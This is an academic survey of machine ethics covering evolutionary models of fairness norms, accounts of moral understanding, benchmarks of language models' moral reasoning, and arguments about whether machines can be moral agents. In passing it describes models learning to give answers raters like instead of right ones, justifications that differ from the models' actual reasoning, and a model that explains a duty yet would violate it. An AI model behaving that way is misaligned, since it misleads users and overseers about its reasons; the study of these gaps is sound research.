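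They apply these standards to the philosopher Brian Skyrms's model of fairness. Two players each demand a share of a cake without consulting each other. If their demands add up to more than the whole cake, both get nothing. Modest players demand a third, fair players a half and greedy players two thirds. Most starting populations end up entirely fair, but a substantial minority end up half modest and half greedy. In that mixture, a modest player always gets a third. A greedy player gets two thirds when it meets a modest one, which happens half the time, so it also averages a third. The population wastes a third of its cake, and fair players can't spread because they would average only a quarter.

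Skyrms removed this outcome by assuming that players are somewhat more likely to meet their own kind. With a correlation of 0.2, a player meets its own kind at least 20% of the time, however rare that kind is, and almost every mixed population becomes fair. D'Arms and colleagues ask why everyone should be correlated. Fair players gain by seeking each other out, but greedy players gain by avoiding each other, and modest players have no reason to care. The table uses their paper's correlation formulas to show how a few fair newcomers would do among modest and greedy players, who average 0.33 in each case.

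| Who meets their own kind more or less often | Modest share of the mixture | Fair newcomers earn |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50% | 0.25 |
| All three types more often | 62.5% | 0.35 |
| Only fair players more often | 50% | 0.30 |
| Fair players more often, greedy players less often | 37.5% | 0.25 |

Fair newcomers can invade only in the second row. Correlation helps them there mainly because it makes greedy players meet each other, which a sensible greedy player would avoid. In the simulations of D'Arms and colleagues, the mixture of greedy and modest players reappeared when only fair players were correlated. The range of starting points that led to this mixture grew by about 67% when greedy players avoided each other, and by another 13% when searching for suitable partners lowered a player's payoff.

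Once everyone is fair, anyone who demands more or less does worse, so fairness will last under any process that favours higher payoffs. Skyrms had argued from this that the details of the process don't matter. But the mixture of greedy and modest is stable too, so stability can't explain why people ended up with fairness rather than the mixture. Harms and Skyrms (2007) defend simple models more generally, arguing that real systems of norms are so complex that intuition about them fails, and that simple models of typical interactions are the only way to make progress. That is a good reason to build such models, but not to trust one whose result changes with an assumption about who meets whom.

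Alexander's *Evolutionary Explanations of Distributive Justice* answered D'Arms and colleagues with a theory of such explanations that was meant to escape their criticisms, and a model in which players have locations. In models of this kind, correlation arises naturally because players who copy their neighbours come to resemble them, and so meet similar players without looking for them. D'Arms and colleagues accept that some correlation is reasonable if people acquire their strategies by teaching or imitation. They doubt that it is reasonable for people who think about what to demand, because a thoughtful person surrounded by modest neighbours would become greedy.

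In a game that people repeat indefinitely, many arrangements are stable. Two hunters can sustain equal shares if each would stop hunting with a partner who took more, but they could sustain a 60–40 split in the same way. The economist Ken Binmore (2006) claims that fairness norms evolved to select one of the infinitely many stable, efficient arrangements. On his account, fairness doesn't have to prevail over greed from every starting point. Herbert Gintis objects in *Behavioral ethics meets natural justice* that moral rules are not solutions to a bargaining problem, and that evolution has given people a real concern for others, which Binmore's self-regarding bargainers lack.

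The same three standards apply to the commitment models. Han tested one model with thousands of random settings, which is a serious check on robustness, but some results do depend on details, such as when a proposer pays for the agreement. Representativeness is a bigger worry, because the main commitment models concern strangers who meet once and can enforce compensation, whereas D'Arms and colleagues presume that most dealings among early humans were between people who knew each other.

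### Why a good explanation doesn't justify a norm

Even if one of these models is entirely correct about how a norm arose, it doesn't follow that anyone ought to obey the norm. The same methods explain bad norms equally well, such as the imaginary town's norm of stopping for nobody. Some populations divide the cake unfairly because of where they started. If spreading were enough to justify a norm, it would justify these norms too.

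The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* separates the contractarian project of trying to justify moral and political arrangements from the evolutionary project of exploring how people with limited rationality might reach certain outcomes by learning. Binmore's book belongs mainly to the second project. He describes it as an attempt to build the theory, based on anthropology and game theory, that the philosopher John Mackie had called for. Mackie denied that there are any objective moral values to justify.

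Popular accounts can slip from describing what people consider right to endorsing it. A summary of Curry's theory published by ProSocial World (2018) states that everyone agrees that cooperating and promoting the common good is right, and suggests that appreciating this could make the world a better place. Perhaps it could, but universal agreement is a fact about what people believe, and the records of 60 societies can't show whether those beliefs are correct.

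An explanation of why a norm persists can still be relevant to what people should do. If equal division persists because it lets strangers share things without fighting, anyone who wants to avoid fights has a reason to support it. Someone who discovers that a norm survives only because people fear punishment may reasonably question it. But in both cases the person also needs a view about what is worth wanting, which the model doesn't supply.

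### Culture and history

Han and Pereira write that their logic programs model moral thinking in a single agent "without addressing the cultural dimension", because it is still absent in machines. They cite the philosopher Jesse Prinz on this dimension. They are referring to their work on individuals. Their evolutionary models do contain a very limited kind of culture, since the players learn from each other.

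D'Arms and colleagues distinguish a strict sense of cultural evolution, in which people pass on behaviour by teaching or imitation, from a looser one, in which people come to favour some ideas over others by any means, including argument. Players who follow the Fermi rule only imitate, choosing whom to imitate by payoff, so no player can persuade another that a profitable norm is unjust.

These models are also designed so that their long-run results don't depend on where the population began. That makes the results easier to interpret, but a real society may not last long enough for the effects of its starting point to disappear. The cake model is more realistic in this respect, because a population's early mixture of strategies can determine whether its descendants share equally.

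A more serious omission is that the set of players never changes. Many of the great moral changes in history were about who counts morally. Abolitionists argued that enslaved people had the same claims as everyone else, rather than proposing a new strategy for an existing game between slave-owners. A model with a fixed list of players and strategies can represent slave-owners learning to cooperate with each other, but not the discovery that they were wronging the people they enslaved.

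Curry and colleagues' evidence is a partial defence. If the same seven kinds of cooperation are equally common in every region, a model of this shared core may not need to represent any particular culture. But the defence works only at a very general level. Respect for prior possession doesn't settle whether a person can own land, a song or another human being, and slave-owners themselves appealed to it. Societies have answered these questions through law, religion, argument and war, and their answers largely determine what their members think they owe each other.

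## Moral understanding and how it might be tested

Someone who believes slavery is wrong must also grasp why it is wrong in order to persuade others, or to recognise the same wrong in a practice that nobody has condemned yet. Philosophers call this moral understanding, and critics of machine ethics often say that machines lack it.

The philosopher Alison Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, explains this grasp as a set of abilities. Suppose a stranger asks a bank clerk for a neighbour's records. Handing them over would be wrong because the neighbour gave the bank these details in confidence and has not agreed to share them. On Hills's account, the clerk understands this if she believes that it would be wrong, believes that this is the reason, and can do the following:

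- follow someone else's explanation of why it would be wrong
- explain it in her own words
- conclude that it would be wrong from the facts about confidence and consent
- reach the right conclusion in a similar case, such as a librarian whom a stranger asks what a neighbour has been reading
- give the right explanation when told that handing over the records would be wrong
- give the right explanation when told the verdict on the similar case

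Similar cases matter most for testing machines, because different reasons may apply in them. If the neighbour herself asks the clerk to send the records to her accountant, the reason for refusing no longer applies, and a clerk who understood that reason will send them. The account also requires the explanation to be correct, since nobody can understand why an act is wrong if it isn't wrong.

### Knowing without understanding

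A clerk can get the right answer without any of these abilities. She might guess, or she might refuse every request, which would be right on most days. A manager she has good reason to trust might also tell her that handing over the records is wrong, without saying why. Hills calls this pure moral testimony and accepts that the clerk could gain knowledge from it. If the manager adds the reason and the clerk can repeat it, she knows why the act is wrong. But she still doesn't understand why if she can't see that the same reason applies when a caller asks only for the neighbour's address.

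Hills compares moral understanding to know-how. Few people learn to swim from an explanation, and people likewise have to practise making moral judgements. The language model Delphi was trained mostly on people's verdicts, which is close to learning from pure moral testimony. Newer models have also been trained on much text in which people argue about their verdicts. It is hard to say whether this counts as practice, but it involves more than being told the answers.

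Testimony is still useful to people who lack understanding. Hills describes a case from the philosopher Karen Jones, in which Peter opposes sexism but is bad at recognising it. Jones thinks that when women he knows call a man sexist, Peter should believe them even if he can't see why. *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) grants that testimony gives people knowledge at best, but denies that this makes it bad to rely on testimony. A machine with poor moral understanding might likewise do well to ask somebody reliable.

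The philosopher Paulina Sliwa disagrees that understanding and knowledge differ in kind. In *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, she argues that moral understanding is the ability to know right from wrong, and that Hills's list of abilities is too narrow. On her view, someone who understands an issue better knows more about it. Even a gut feeling that something is wrong can be an instance of moral understanding, as *Idealization in Moral Understanding* points out.

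Sliwa's account would make moral understanding easier for machines to achieve in one way, because a system could have it without being able to explain anything. But Sliwa also objects that Hills can't account for the importance of first-person experience. Someone whose friend has betrayed them may understand what is wrong with betrayal better than someone who has only read about it, and a language model has learned about betrayal only from text.

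### The objection applied to three systems

Critics can use the idea of understanding to argue against moral machines in general:

1. A morally competent agent must understand why acts are right or wrong.
2. A system can derive or predict moral verdicts without understanding them.
3. Therefore, systems that derive or predict moral verdicts are not morally competent.

The conclusion doesn't follow. A child can get a sum right by copying the answer, but that doesn't show that every child who gets it right has copied. The two premises show only that correct verdicts don't prove competence. To reach the stronger conclusion, a critic has to show that a particular system lacks understanding.

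Some people would also reject the first premise. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, the philosopher Seth Lazar separates the ability to recognise and understand reasons from the disposition to act as they require. Someone might be terrible at understanding reasons and still tend to do the right thing. This is plausible for a kind person in familiar surroundings, but less reassuring for a machine that will face situations its designers did not foresee. The practical case for machine ethics was that machines would face such situations.

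The table shows how three systems from the field's past and present perform on the abilities Hills identifies. It combines the abilities that involve giving explanations.

| | Trolley logic program | Commitment proposer | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow an explanation | Only if someone writes it as rules | No | Apparently |
| Give an explanation | Can output the rule it applied | No | Yes, fluently |
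| Draw the conclusion from the reasons | Yes | No | Usually |
| Judge a similar case | Only if someone describes it in the program's terms | No | Often, but unreliably |

The logic program does better than critics might expect, because abduction lets it work backwards from a conclusion to an explanation, and it applies the same rule every time. It is weaker on new cases. Pereira and Saptawijaya's test for triple effect gives the intended verdict on the Loop case but also seems to permit terror bombing, which suggests that its reason for the Loop verdict isn't quite right. A person must also notice which facts matter and write them down before the program can start. Lazar calls the idea of translating Kant's categorical imperative into a programming language "obviously ludicrous", because the systems of the time had none of the perception that even basic moral skill requires. This criticism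 is fair to make of the program's understanding but too harsh on the logic, which has exposed real gaps in moral theories.

The commitment proposer fails completely because it has no belief that breaking agreements is wrong, so it has nothing to explain. The critic's conclusion is correct here, although few modellers would dispute it.

A language model seems to have all the abilities on the list. It can explain why the clerk should refuse, apply the point to the librarian, and notice that the accountant's case is different. The critic therefore needs evidence that the model only appears to have these abilities.

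### The facsimile problem

In 2026 Julia Haas, Joshua May and colleagues at Google DeepMind and several universities published a roadmap in *Nature* for collecting such evidence. According to UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of May's university, its central distinction is between moral performance, which means producing morally appropriate outputs, and moral competence, which means producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. May thinks current systems lack this competence but future ones might have it.

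The roadmap calls the main obstacle the facsimile problem. *Anthropomorphism in the Age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as the difficulty of telling whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes it as the possibility that a model may imitate the surface of moral reasoning while lacking stable commitments. These descriptions call for different tests. Researchers can detect a model that is repeating what it has read by giving it a new case, and they can detect unstable commitments by asking about the same case in different words.

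The roadmap recommends both. Its example of a new case involves artificial insemination and a father becoming his own half-brother. In a simpler case of the same sort, a man donates sperm to his father and stepmother and so becomes the biological father of his own half-brother. A model that responded to familiar phrases might condemn this as incest, although no relatives have had sex.

Researchers should also vary both the details that matter morally and those that don't. Deceiving your spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if you are planning a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. The roadmap cites a study in which models gave opposite answers to identical questions depending on whether they had to choose from a list or reply briefly in their own words.

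### What the tests had measured

Most earlier research did not test for competence in this sense. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated the ethical competence of language models.

| What the papers examined | Number of papers |
|---|---|
| The model's verdicts | 68 |
| Its justifications | 33 |
| Whether it can pick out and weigh the morally relevant features | 23 |
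| Whether a prompt can steer it towards a different ethical outlook | 13 |
| Whether it notices that it needs more information | 3 |

In 52 of the papers, researchers compared the model's verdicts with a reference answer, such as the view of most crowd workers. Snoswell and colleagues object that reasonable people often disagree about moral questions, so there may be no single correct answer to compare with. Only ten papers evaluated whether a verdict was reasonable.

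They also found that nearly all the papers used scenarios in which somebody had already selected the morally relevant facts. Only one gave models a raw stream of information. This matters because Hills's account starts after the relevant facts have been identified, and competence also requires noticing them. Someone who can draw the right conclusion from the fact that a neighbour spoke in confidence may still fail to notice that fact in a long conversation about something else.

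Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, tested this kind of noticing. They split moral competence into five tasks: identifying the relevant features of a situation, deciding how important each is, explaining why it matters, combining these reasons into a judgement, and recognising what else one would need to know. In their first experiment, six models and a group of non-philosophers responded to 12 published vignettes. Then 590 people compared pairs of responses without being told which came from a model.

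On these vignettes, no model did significantly worse than the humans on any of the five tasks, and GPT-4o did significantly better on four. Its estimated advantage at identifying relevant features corresponds to winning about 58% of comparisons with a human response. The comparison somewhat favoured the humans, because Kilov and colleagues had picked the best of four to six human responses to each vignette.

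The second experiment used 12 unpublished stories, with morally loaded language removed and irrelevant details included. Several models now did significantly worse than the humans at identifying what mattered. *Language Model Moral Competence*, an overview by Lazar's research group, MINT, reports an estimated log-odds of −0.35 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That corresponds to winning about 41% of comparisons with a human, down from about 53% in the first experiment.

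The reversal supports the suspicion that earlier tests made the task easier for the models. But the experiment can't show what caused the drop, because the new stories differed from the old ones in several ways. The models could not have memorised them, the wording gave fewer hints, and there was more irrelevant detail. All six models have since been replaced by much stronger ones. The ratings also measure which response ordinary readers preferred, and readers may miss the same features as the writers.

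### MoReBench and its reanalysis

*MoReBench* (2025) instead had 53 people with training or experience in moral philosophy write marking criteria for 1,000 dilemmas. In some, a person wants advice, and in others an AI system has to act by itself. There are 23,018 criteria, at least 20 for each dilemma, and each has a weight between −3 and 3. The marks depend on the reasoning, so a model can do well whichever option it recommends. The language model GPT-oss-120b did the marking.

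The main tests scored the reasoning that 14 models produced before answering 500 of the dilemmas, or a summary of that reasoning where the company hides the original. On average, the models met 81.1% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice but only 47.9% of those about logically weighing one consideration against another. The paper's text gives lower averages, 77.5% and 41.5%, which don't match its figures for the individual models. Qwen3-235B did best at weighing, with 65.1%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst, with 26.9%. Scores barely correlated with results on well-known tests of mathematics, programming and general knowledge.

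These results look less poor beside those of experts, whose own answers also fell well short of full marks. To check that the criteria did not favour one conclusion, two groups of experts wrote good answers of about 500 words that argued for opposite sides of 30 dilemmas. Their average scores were 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1. The similar averages suggest that the criteria did not favour either side, but the low scores show that a thoughtful person can leave out much of what another expert considers important.

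In June 2026 Zhu and Lazar, in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, used the same data to reach a more favourable conclusion. They thought it unfair to compare a model's essay with a philosopher's checklist, so they asked models to write checklists too. On 100 dilemmas, the models' lists included most of the points on the human lists:

| | Share of human points in the model's list | Score of the model's essay |
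|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9 |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5 |

The models' lists also contained points that the humans had left out. In a set of 100 dilemmas chosen to favour the humans, Zhu and Lazar counted 5,748 such instances, compared with 2,542 points that appeared only on the human lists. But nearly half of the models' extra points concerned practical wisdom or the framing of the answer, such as offering actionable steps, and Zhu and Lazar accept that some of these may not be moral considerations.

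They then looked at why the essays had scored badly. MoReBench's experts were supposed to write criteria that each covered a single point and that most good answers would meet. Many of their criteria demanded more, such as requiring an answer to mention a consideration and explain how it affected the conclusion. GPT-5.4 rewrote the criteria that broke the rule that most good answers should meet them, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes. The revision altered 44% of the criteria, and the average essay score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

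The reanalysis shows that the low scores were partly a result of how the experts had written the criteria, but it is weaker evidence that the models reason well. More general criteria are easier to meet, and the two models that decided which ones to loosen were also being tested. After the criteria were loosened, Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89.0 and GPT-5.4 scored 89.9. Basic moral analysis may not need a large model, but a long list of standard considerations, such as honesty and the interests of everyone affected, would probably match most of a philosopher's points on almost any dilemma. A person could write such a list without knowing which point should decide the matter.

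Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that marking criteria can't show whether a recommendation follows from the reasoning before it, and that their results don't settle whether models reach their judgements for the right sort of reasons. Lazar had co-written both *Discerning What Matters* and *Beyond Verdicts*, so the favourable reading comes from someone who had already published on the models' failures.

### Cases designed to catch imitation

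A better test would use groups of related cases. The bank example has four. The last two columns compare a system that responds to the reason with one that has learned to refuse any request for private information.

| Case | Right answer | Responds to the reason | Always refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger asks the clerk for a neighbour's records | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| The stranger asks on a Tuesday | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
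| A stranger asks a librarian what the neighbour reads | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| The neighbour asks the clerk to send her records to her accountant | Send | Send | Refuse |

The system that always refuses gets three of the four right, so an ordinary verdict score of 75% would make it look fairly competent. It would score zero if researchers gave credit only for getting all four right. They could make the test harder by hiding the neighbour's request in a long exchange about her mortgage.

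The same method can test an explanation. If a model's stated reason for refusing is confidentiality, researchers can remove the confidentiality, change nothing else, and see whether the answer changes. Pereira and Saptawijaya use this counterfactual test for harms, and it has the same weakness here when there is more than one sufficient reason. If the caller also plans to rob the neighbour, the model should still refuse without the confidentiality, even if its explanation was correct. Researchers would have to remove the reasons both separately and together.

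Existing tests of this kind have found that models answer inconsistently. *MORABLES* (Marcuzzo, Zangari and colleagues, 2025) asked models to choose the moral of a fable, then altered the fables or the framing of the question. The best models contradicted their own answers in roughly 20% of cases, depending on the framing. Models built for step-by-step reasoning did no better.

*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) used the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development to classify the language in 13 models' justifications. Most people rarely reach the highest stages, which involve appealing to general principles instead of rules or approval. The models used the language of these stages almost all the time, whatever the dilemma, and some chose actions that did not fit it. The paper calls this "moral ventriloquism". It proposes testing models with pairs of dilemmas in which the answer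 that sounds most principled is wrong, so that a model can't succeed by sounding wise.

Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, let nine models choose their own verdicts on 200 dilemmas and then cross-examined the models. A judge model identified the type of argument each model used, such as an argument from consequences or from an established rule, and asked the questions that usually expose weaknesses in arguments of that type. Two judge models scored the replies. The nine models defended themselves well overall, and their most common failure was not giving sufficient grounds for their conclusions.

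Henselmans and colleagues ran this procedure separately on the reasoning a model produced before its verdict and on the justification it gave afterwards. For every model they could compare, the two used different types of argument in at least 20% of dilemmas. The justification could have been invented for the reader, though people also decide for one reason and give another that their listener will find easier to accept. Some of the differences may come from the single judge that classified the arguments. For Claude and Gemini, the researchers had only the companies' summaries of the reasoning.

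Cross-examination should expose a model that has memorised a conclusion, but it is less likely to expose one that has learned to argue, because the training text contains many examples of people answering objections.

A model can pass a test of moral understanding without having that understanding, and it can also fail for reasons unrelated to morality. When RIET Lab gave twelve models a moral principle to apply to a case, the models scored low, but follow-up experiments traced much of the problem to the required output format and the framing of the task.

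### If a model passed every test

Suppose a model gave the right verdict and explanation across thousands of new groups of cases, in any wording, and found the relevant facts by itself. On Hills's account, that would be very strong evidence of understanding, which she defines largely by what someone can do. A critic who still called it a facsimile would need to explain what else the model lacks, because a process that responds to every change in the reasons and ignores every change that doesn't matter is doing more than repeating patterns from its training data.

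One answer is that moral understanding requires an inner process with the right structure. As Henselmans and colleagues describe the facsimile problem, a language model's design does not guarantee that the process behind its moral outputs resembles the reasoning those outputs seem to express. Looking inside the model could help detect shortcuts that tests had missed. It is less clear why the process must resemble a human one, since people credit one another with understanding without checking the structure of their reasoning.

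Hills also requires the clerk to believe that handing over the records is wrong. Some philosophers doubt that language models have beliefs, and testing models on moral dilemmas will not settle the question. Followers of Sliwa could add that a model has never been betrayed or bereaved. A model might learn what matters in another way if such experience is only a means of learning it, but if the experience is part of understanding, no test of verdicts and explanations can show that a model understands.

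Test writers have to decide which changes matter morally, so on questions that divide people, a model might fail only because its answers differ from the writers' own. They can reduce this risk by using cases on which nearly everyone agrees, but widespread agreement can be mistaken, as it once was about slavery.

Snoswell and colleagues point out that a model's ability to understand moral concepts doesn't predict whether its behaviour will conform to them. A model could correctly explain why the clerk should refuse to hand over the records, then hand them over when given the clerk's job.

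## Acting for reasons, feeling and moral authority

A better model might explain why the clerk should refuse to hand over the records, and might itself refuse if it had the clerk's job. Some critics would still deny that it was a moral agent. Their objections would apply even to a machine that never gave a wrong verdict or a bad explanation.

### Can anyone write morality down?

The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser looked for objections to autonomous weapons that better technology could not remove. These weapons select and attack targets without a human controlling them. According to Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots* (2015), one of their arguments runs as follows:

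1. A machine can exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement is codifiable, meaning that a complete list of principles could capture it.
2. Moral judgement is not codifiable.
3. Therefore, machines cannot exercise moral judgement.

For the second premise, they cite Dancy and John McDowell, who wrote that however subtle a moral code is, applying it mechanically will sometimes seem wrong. Véliz (2021) gives an example in *Moral zombies*. A programmer who wants a machine not to make people suffer might tell it not to make them cry. But vaccinations make children cry, so the programmer would have to add an exception. Véliz thinks the machine would still be following a substitute for morality, and would go wrong in any case nobody had foreseen.

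The first premise is harder to defend. A neural network runs on explicit instructions, but they specify how to do arithmetic, not which acts are wrong. Philosophical Disquisitions points out that a programmer can let a machine infer its own standards from cases, as Guarini's network did. Purves and colleagues also cite the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who argued that no list of instructions could reproduce the tacit knowledge behind human decisions. Yet language models now hold conversations, which require a lot of tacit knowledge that nobody has written down as rules.

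Purves and colleagues accept that their premises might be false. They claim only that the premises, if true, are true of all future machines too. That is correct, but it doesn't make the premises any more likely to be true.

Véliz's worry about substitutes applies to machines that learn. If people train a model by rating its answers, their ratings are a substitute for morality too, and the model may learn to give answers that raters like instead of answers that are morally right. But researchers can test how often this happens. The worry is therefore a reason to distrust particular machines, but it doesn't prove that no machine can exercise moral judgement.

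### Acting for the right reasons

The second argument from Purves and colleagues grants that a machine might make moral decisions as well as a person does:

1. Anyone who decides whether to kill should act for the right reasons.
2. Acting for a reason requires certain attitudes, such as a desire combined with a belief, or a belief that something counts in favour of the act.
3. Machines have no such attitudes.
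4. Therefore, it is wrong to let machines decide whether to kill.

They compare the weapon to a sociopathic soldier who obeys the laws of war but doesn't care whether anyone lives or dies. Many people would be uneasy about an army of such soldiers, however well it behaved.

Acting on this unease may do too much harm to be justified. Philosophical Disquisitions describes a hypothetical soldier who has sound moral judgement but is slow and picks the wrong target 20% of the time, compared with 5% for a weapon that can't act for moral reasons. Over 1,000 attacks, using the soldier would mean 150 more attacks on the wrong target. Purves and colleagues accept that such an advantage could outweigh their objection, so they don't call for an absolute ban. Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, rejects the argument as unsound.

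The third premise matters for every moral machine, not only for weapons. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, answers it by examining what beliefs and desires are. Some philosophers define a belief as an inner representation, others by the pattern of behaviour it explains, and others by its causes and effects. None of these definitions includes a feeling. A woman who packs her passport for Zurich believes that Switzerland is a country, but believing this doesn't feel like anything. Desires can be similar. A teacher's want for a marker to write on the whiteboard is a desire because, together with her beliefs about where the markers are, it leads her to fetch one.

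On these accounts, a machine without feelings could believe that helping a stranger is right and want to do what is right. Semler says that if it helped the stranger because of this belief and desire, it would be acting for a moral reason.

The example needs a small change to meet the standard of the philosopher Nomy Arpaly, whom Véliz quotes. Arpaly holds that people deserve praise when they act for the reasons that make the act right. Helping the stranger is right because the stranger needs help. A machine that only wanted to do whatever was right might know this and still be moved by something else. But Semler also allows a machine without feelings to want other people to be well off, and a machine that helped because of that desire would meet Arpaly's standard.

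All this shows only that a machine could act for reasons. In the doctoral thesis *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Semler (2025) argues that existing language models and reinforcement learning systems have no beliefs or desires, and so do not really act at all. Semler concludes that people should not delegate moral decisions to these systems, even if their outputs are reliable, because doing so replaces moral actions with mere behaviour. Purves and colleagues reached a similar conclusion. However, a commander who chooses the more accurate weapon to spare civilians has acted for a moral reason, even if the weapon has not. Something may be lost when nobody judges each attack separately, but it is hard to believe that this loss is worse than 150 attacks on the wrong people.

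### The Kantian version

Functional accounts of belief and desire don't answer Sanwoolu's Kantian objection, which grants machines a functional equivalent of judgement but not morality. For Kant, moral agents are autonomous. They recognise what morality demands and impose those demands on themselves, without needing an outside authority. A Kantian can therefore argue:

1. A moral agent binds itself by the moral law.
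2. A machine that tests maxims does so only because its makers set it to.
3. Therefore, the machine can judge as a moral agent would without being one.

Olson's logic fits this description. It can prove that Karli's false promise is impermissible, but the universal law is in the program because Olson put it there.

A defender of moral machines can reply that people also get their values from outside, through upbringing and culture. These values are presumably a person's own because the person can examine them and go on endorsing them. None of the Kantian programs can examine the universal law in this way. A machine that could might also reject the law, and few designers would want to give it that freedom.

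Kantians have less reason than other critics to demand that artificial agents have feelings. As Semler notes, they think people should follow the moral law whatever they happen to want or feel.

### Moral zombies

In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a person and behaves in the same way, but has no experiences. It cries at sad films without feeling sad. Véliz asks whether a creature like this could be a moral agent. A moral zombie gives to charity, keeps promises and sometimes betrays its friends, but feels no empathy, guilt or pain. Véliz thinks that algorithms resemble moral zombies in some of what they do, and that neither can be moral agents:

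1. A moral agent must be able to act for moral reasons.
2. Only a being that values things can act for moral reasons.
3. Only a being that feels can value things.
4. Algorithms and zombies do not feel.
5. Therefore, algorithms and zombies are not moral agents.

Someone's aching arms would give a person a reason to help carry their heavy shopping. According to Véliz, they would only trigger an instruction in a robot, because it has no desires and no idea what aching arms feel like. Similarly, if a zombie steps on your foot and moves when you say that it hurts, it is unclear whether the zombie has responded to your reason, since it has never felt pain. Véliz doesn't require an agent to have felt every kind of pain. People who have never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour, because they know what some pain is like.

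Semler, whose thesis Véliz supervised, replies that an agent can know a great deal about pain without feeling any. It can know that people in pain want the pain to stop, what causes pain, and that causing it is usually wrong. Semler argues that this is enough for it to know what it ought to do. People also understand wrongs far from their own experience, such as hurting an octopus, even though nobody knows what it is like to be an octopus in pain. And someone who has been sad shouldn't assume they therefore understand another person's depression.

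These examples all concern conscious beings, as Semler admits, so they don't show that an agent could understand pain without ever having felt anything. Semler asks Véliz's side to explain why a little experience should matter so much. If having once burned a finger doesn't tell you what it is like to be a refugee, it is unclear why you need that experience to understand that refugees have a claim to help.

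The bank example raises another difficulty for Véliz. If the clerk gives the neighbour's records to a stranger who only glances at them, the neighbour may never find out or suffer, but the clerk has still wronged her. Understanding this wrong requires understanding confidentiality and consent, and it is not obvious how knowing what pain feels like would help.

Véliz can still rely on the third premise and say that a machine might understand confidentiality without caring about it. For an AI that feels nothing, Véliz writes, values are at most items on a list, perhaps with numerical weights. This is a fair description of MedEthEx, which compares duties by their scores. Whether it fits every possible machine depends on what caring is. A machine without feelings could care about someone if caring means being disposed to notice their needs, to give up other goals for them and to keep trying when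 the first attempt fails, but not if caring has to feel like something. Semler's argument doesn't settle which view of caring is right, and it is compatible with theories of responsibility that give emotions a central place.

Other philosophers also disagree about whether moral responsibility requires felt experience. Neil Levy argues that it requires only access consciousness, meaning that information is available to an agent for reasoning and action. *Equal Rights for Zombies?* (2019) disputes this and defends the importance of felt experience. Bernáth (2021), in *Can Autonomous Agents Without Phenomenal Consciousness Be Morally Responsible?*, notes that most defenders of responsibility without felt experience rely on much the same argument, and finds that argument inadequate as it stands.

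Véliz has a practical reason for denying that algorithms are moral agents. Some American for-profit colleges have used algorithms to find customers for expensive degrees of little value, targeting people in the poorest postcodes who have clicked on advertisements for payday loans. If the public blamed the algorithm, the people who designed and used it might escape blame. That is a good reason to hold those people responsible, but it doesn't show that the algorithm isn't a moral agent. Employers can be responsible for what they tell their staff to do, even though the staff are moral agents too.

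### A decision that belongs to Adam

*Why machines cannot be moral* (Sparrow, 2021) draws on the philosopher Raimond Gaita and begins with the nature of moral dilemmas rather than the nature of machines. In its main example, Adam's father, Zack, is in a coma after a car accident and has left no instructions. Adam, an only child, must decide whether to continue treatment. If the doctors stop, Zack will probably die, and his organs could save three people. If they continue, he will probably live another ten years in worse health. Zack is a utilitarian philosopher, though he has often put his own family and friends first.

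Adam loves his father and can't decide. A friend tells him about an app, trained on ethics journals and interviews with ethicists, that accurately predicts what a panel of experts would advise. Adam follows its advice and sleeps well that night.

Sparrow thinks that Adam has been foolish and shallow, and contrasts him with Brian, who uses an app to work out what a mortgage will cost. Nobody would call Brian shallow. If his app turns out to be wrong, he can say that he relied on the best advice available. Adam can't excuse himself in that way, because the decision was still his, and so is any remorse. Sparrow's argument against moral machines is roughly this:

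1. A moral dilemma belongs to a particular person, who may feel remorse for deciding wrongly and cannot hand the decision to someone else.
2. A machine's decisions do not belong to it in this way, because we cannot make sense of a machine feeling remorse.
3. Therefore, machines cannot make moral decisions of their own.

Sparrow would not count a penalty like the guilt cost γ as remorse. He argues that we can talk about real remorse only where we can tell it from pretence, and that we do this from people's faces, voices and lives. Nothing a machine printed could establish the difference. This seems to make remorse depend too much on bodily expression, since someone with complete paralysis can feel remorse that nobody else can see. Sparrow could answer that we understand this case only because we know what remorse is in an ordinary human life.

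Sparrow also argues that a machine can't have moral authority:

1. The force of a moral claim depends partly on the life and character of the person who makes it.
2. Machines have no lives of the kind that could give their words this force.
3. Therefore, machines have no moral authority, and can advise people only as a book can.

This explains why a sentence can be profound when a wise person says it and banal when printed on a tea towel. It also explains why Adam might learn more from someone who has made the same decision about a parent than from an expert in ethics.

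Gogoshin (2023) answers with another version of the story in *On the Possibility of Moral Machines*. Adam has used an AI called Hal for so long that it can predict most of his choices. He is too distressed to decide about his father, and time is running out. He would like to ask whoever knew his father best, but that is Adam himself, so he asks Hal, which knows Adam best. Hal predicts which decision would fit Adam's values and history, and his father's values. Adam takes the advice, knowing that he will have to live with the result. Gogoshin thinks we would not criticise Adam for this.

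The new story makes Adam's choice look better, but partly because Sparrow's first premise holds in it. Hal's advice is useful because the dilemma is Adam's, and Adam keeps the responsibility. Hal also has no moral authority of its own in the story, since it reports what follows from Adam's existing values. If those values were selfish, Hal would presumably give him selfish advice.

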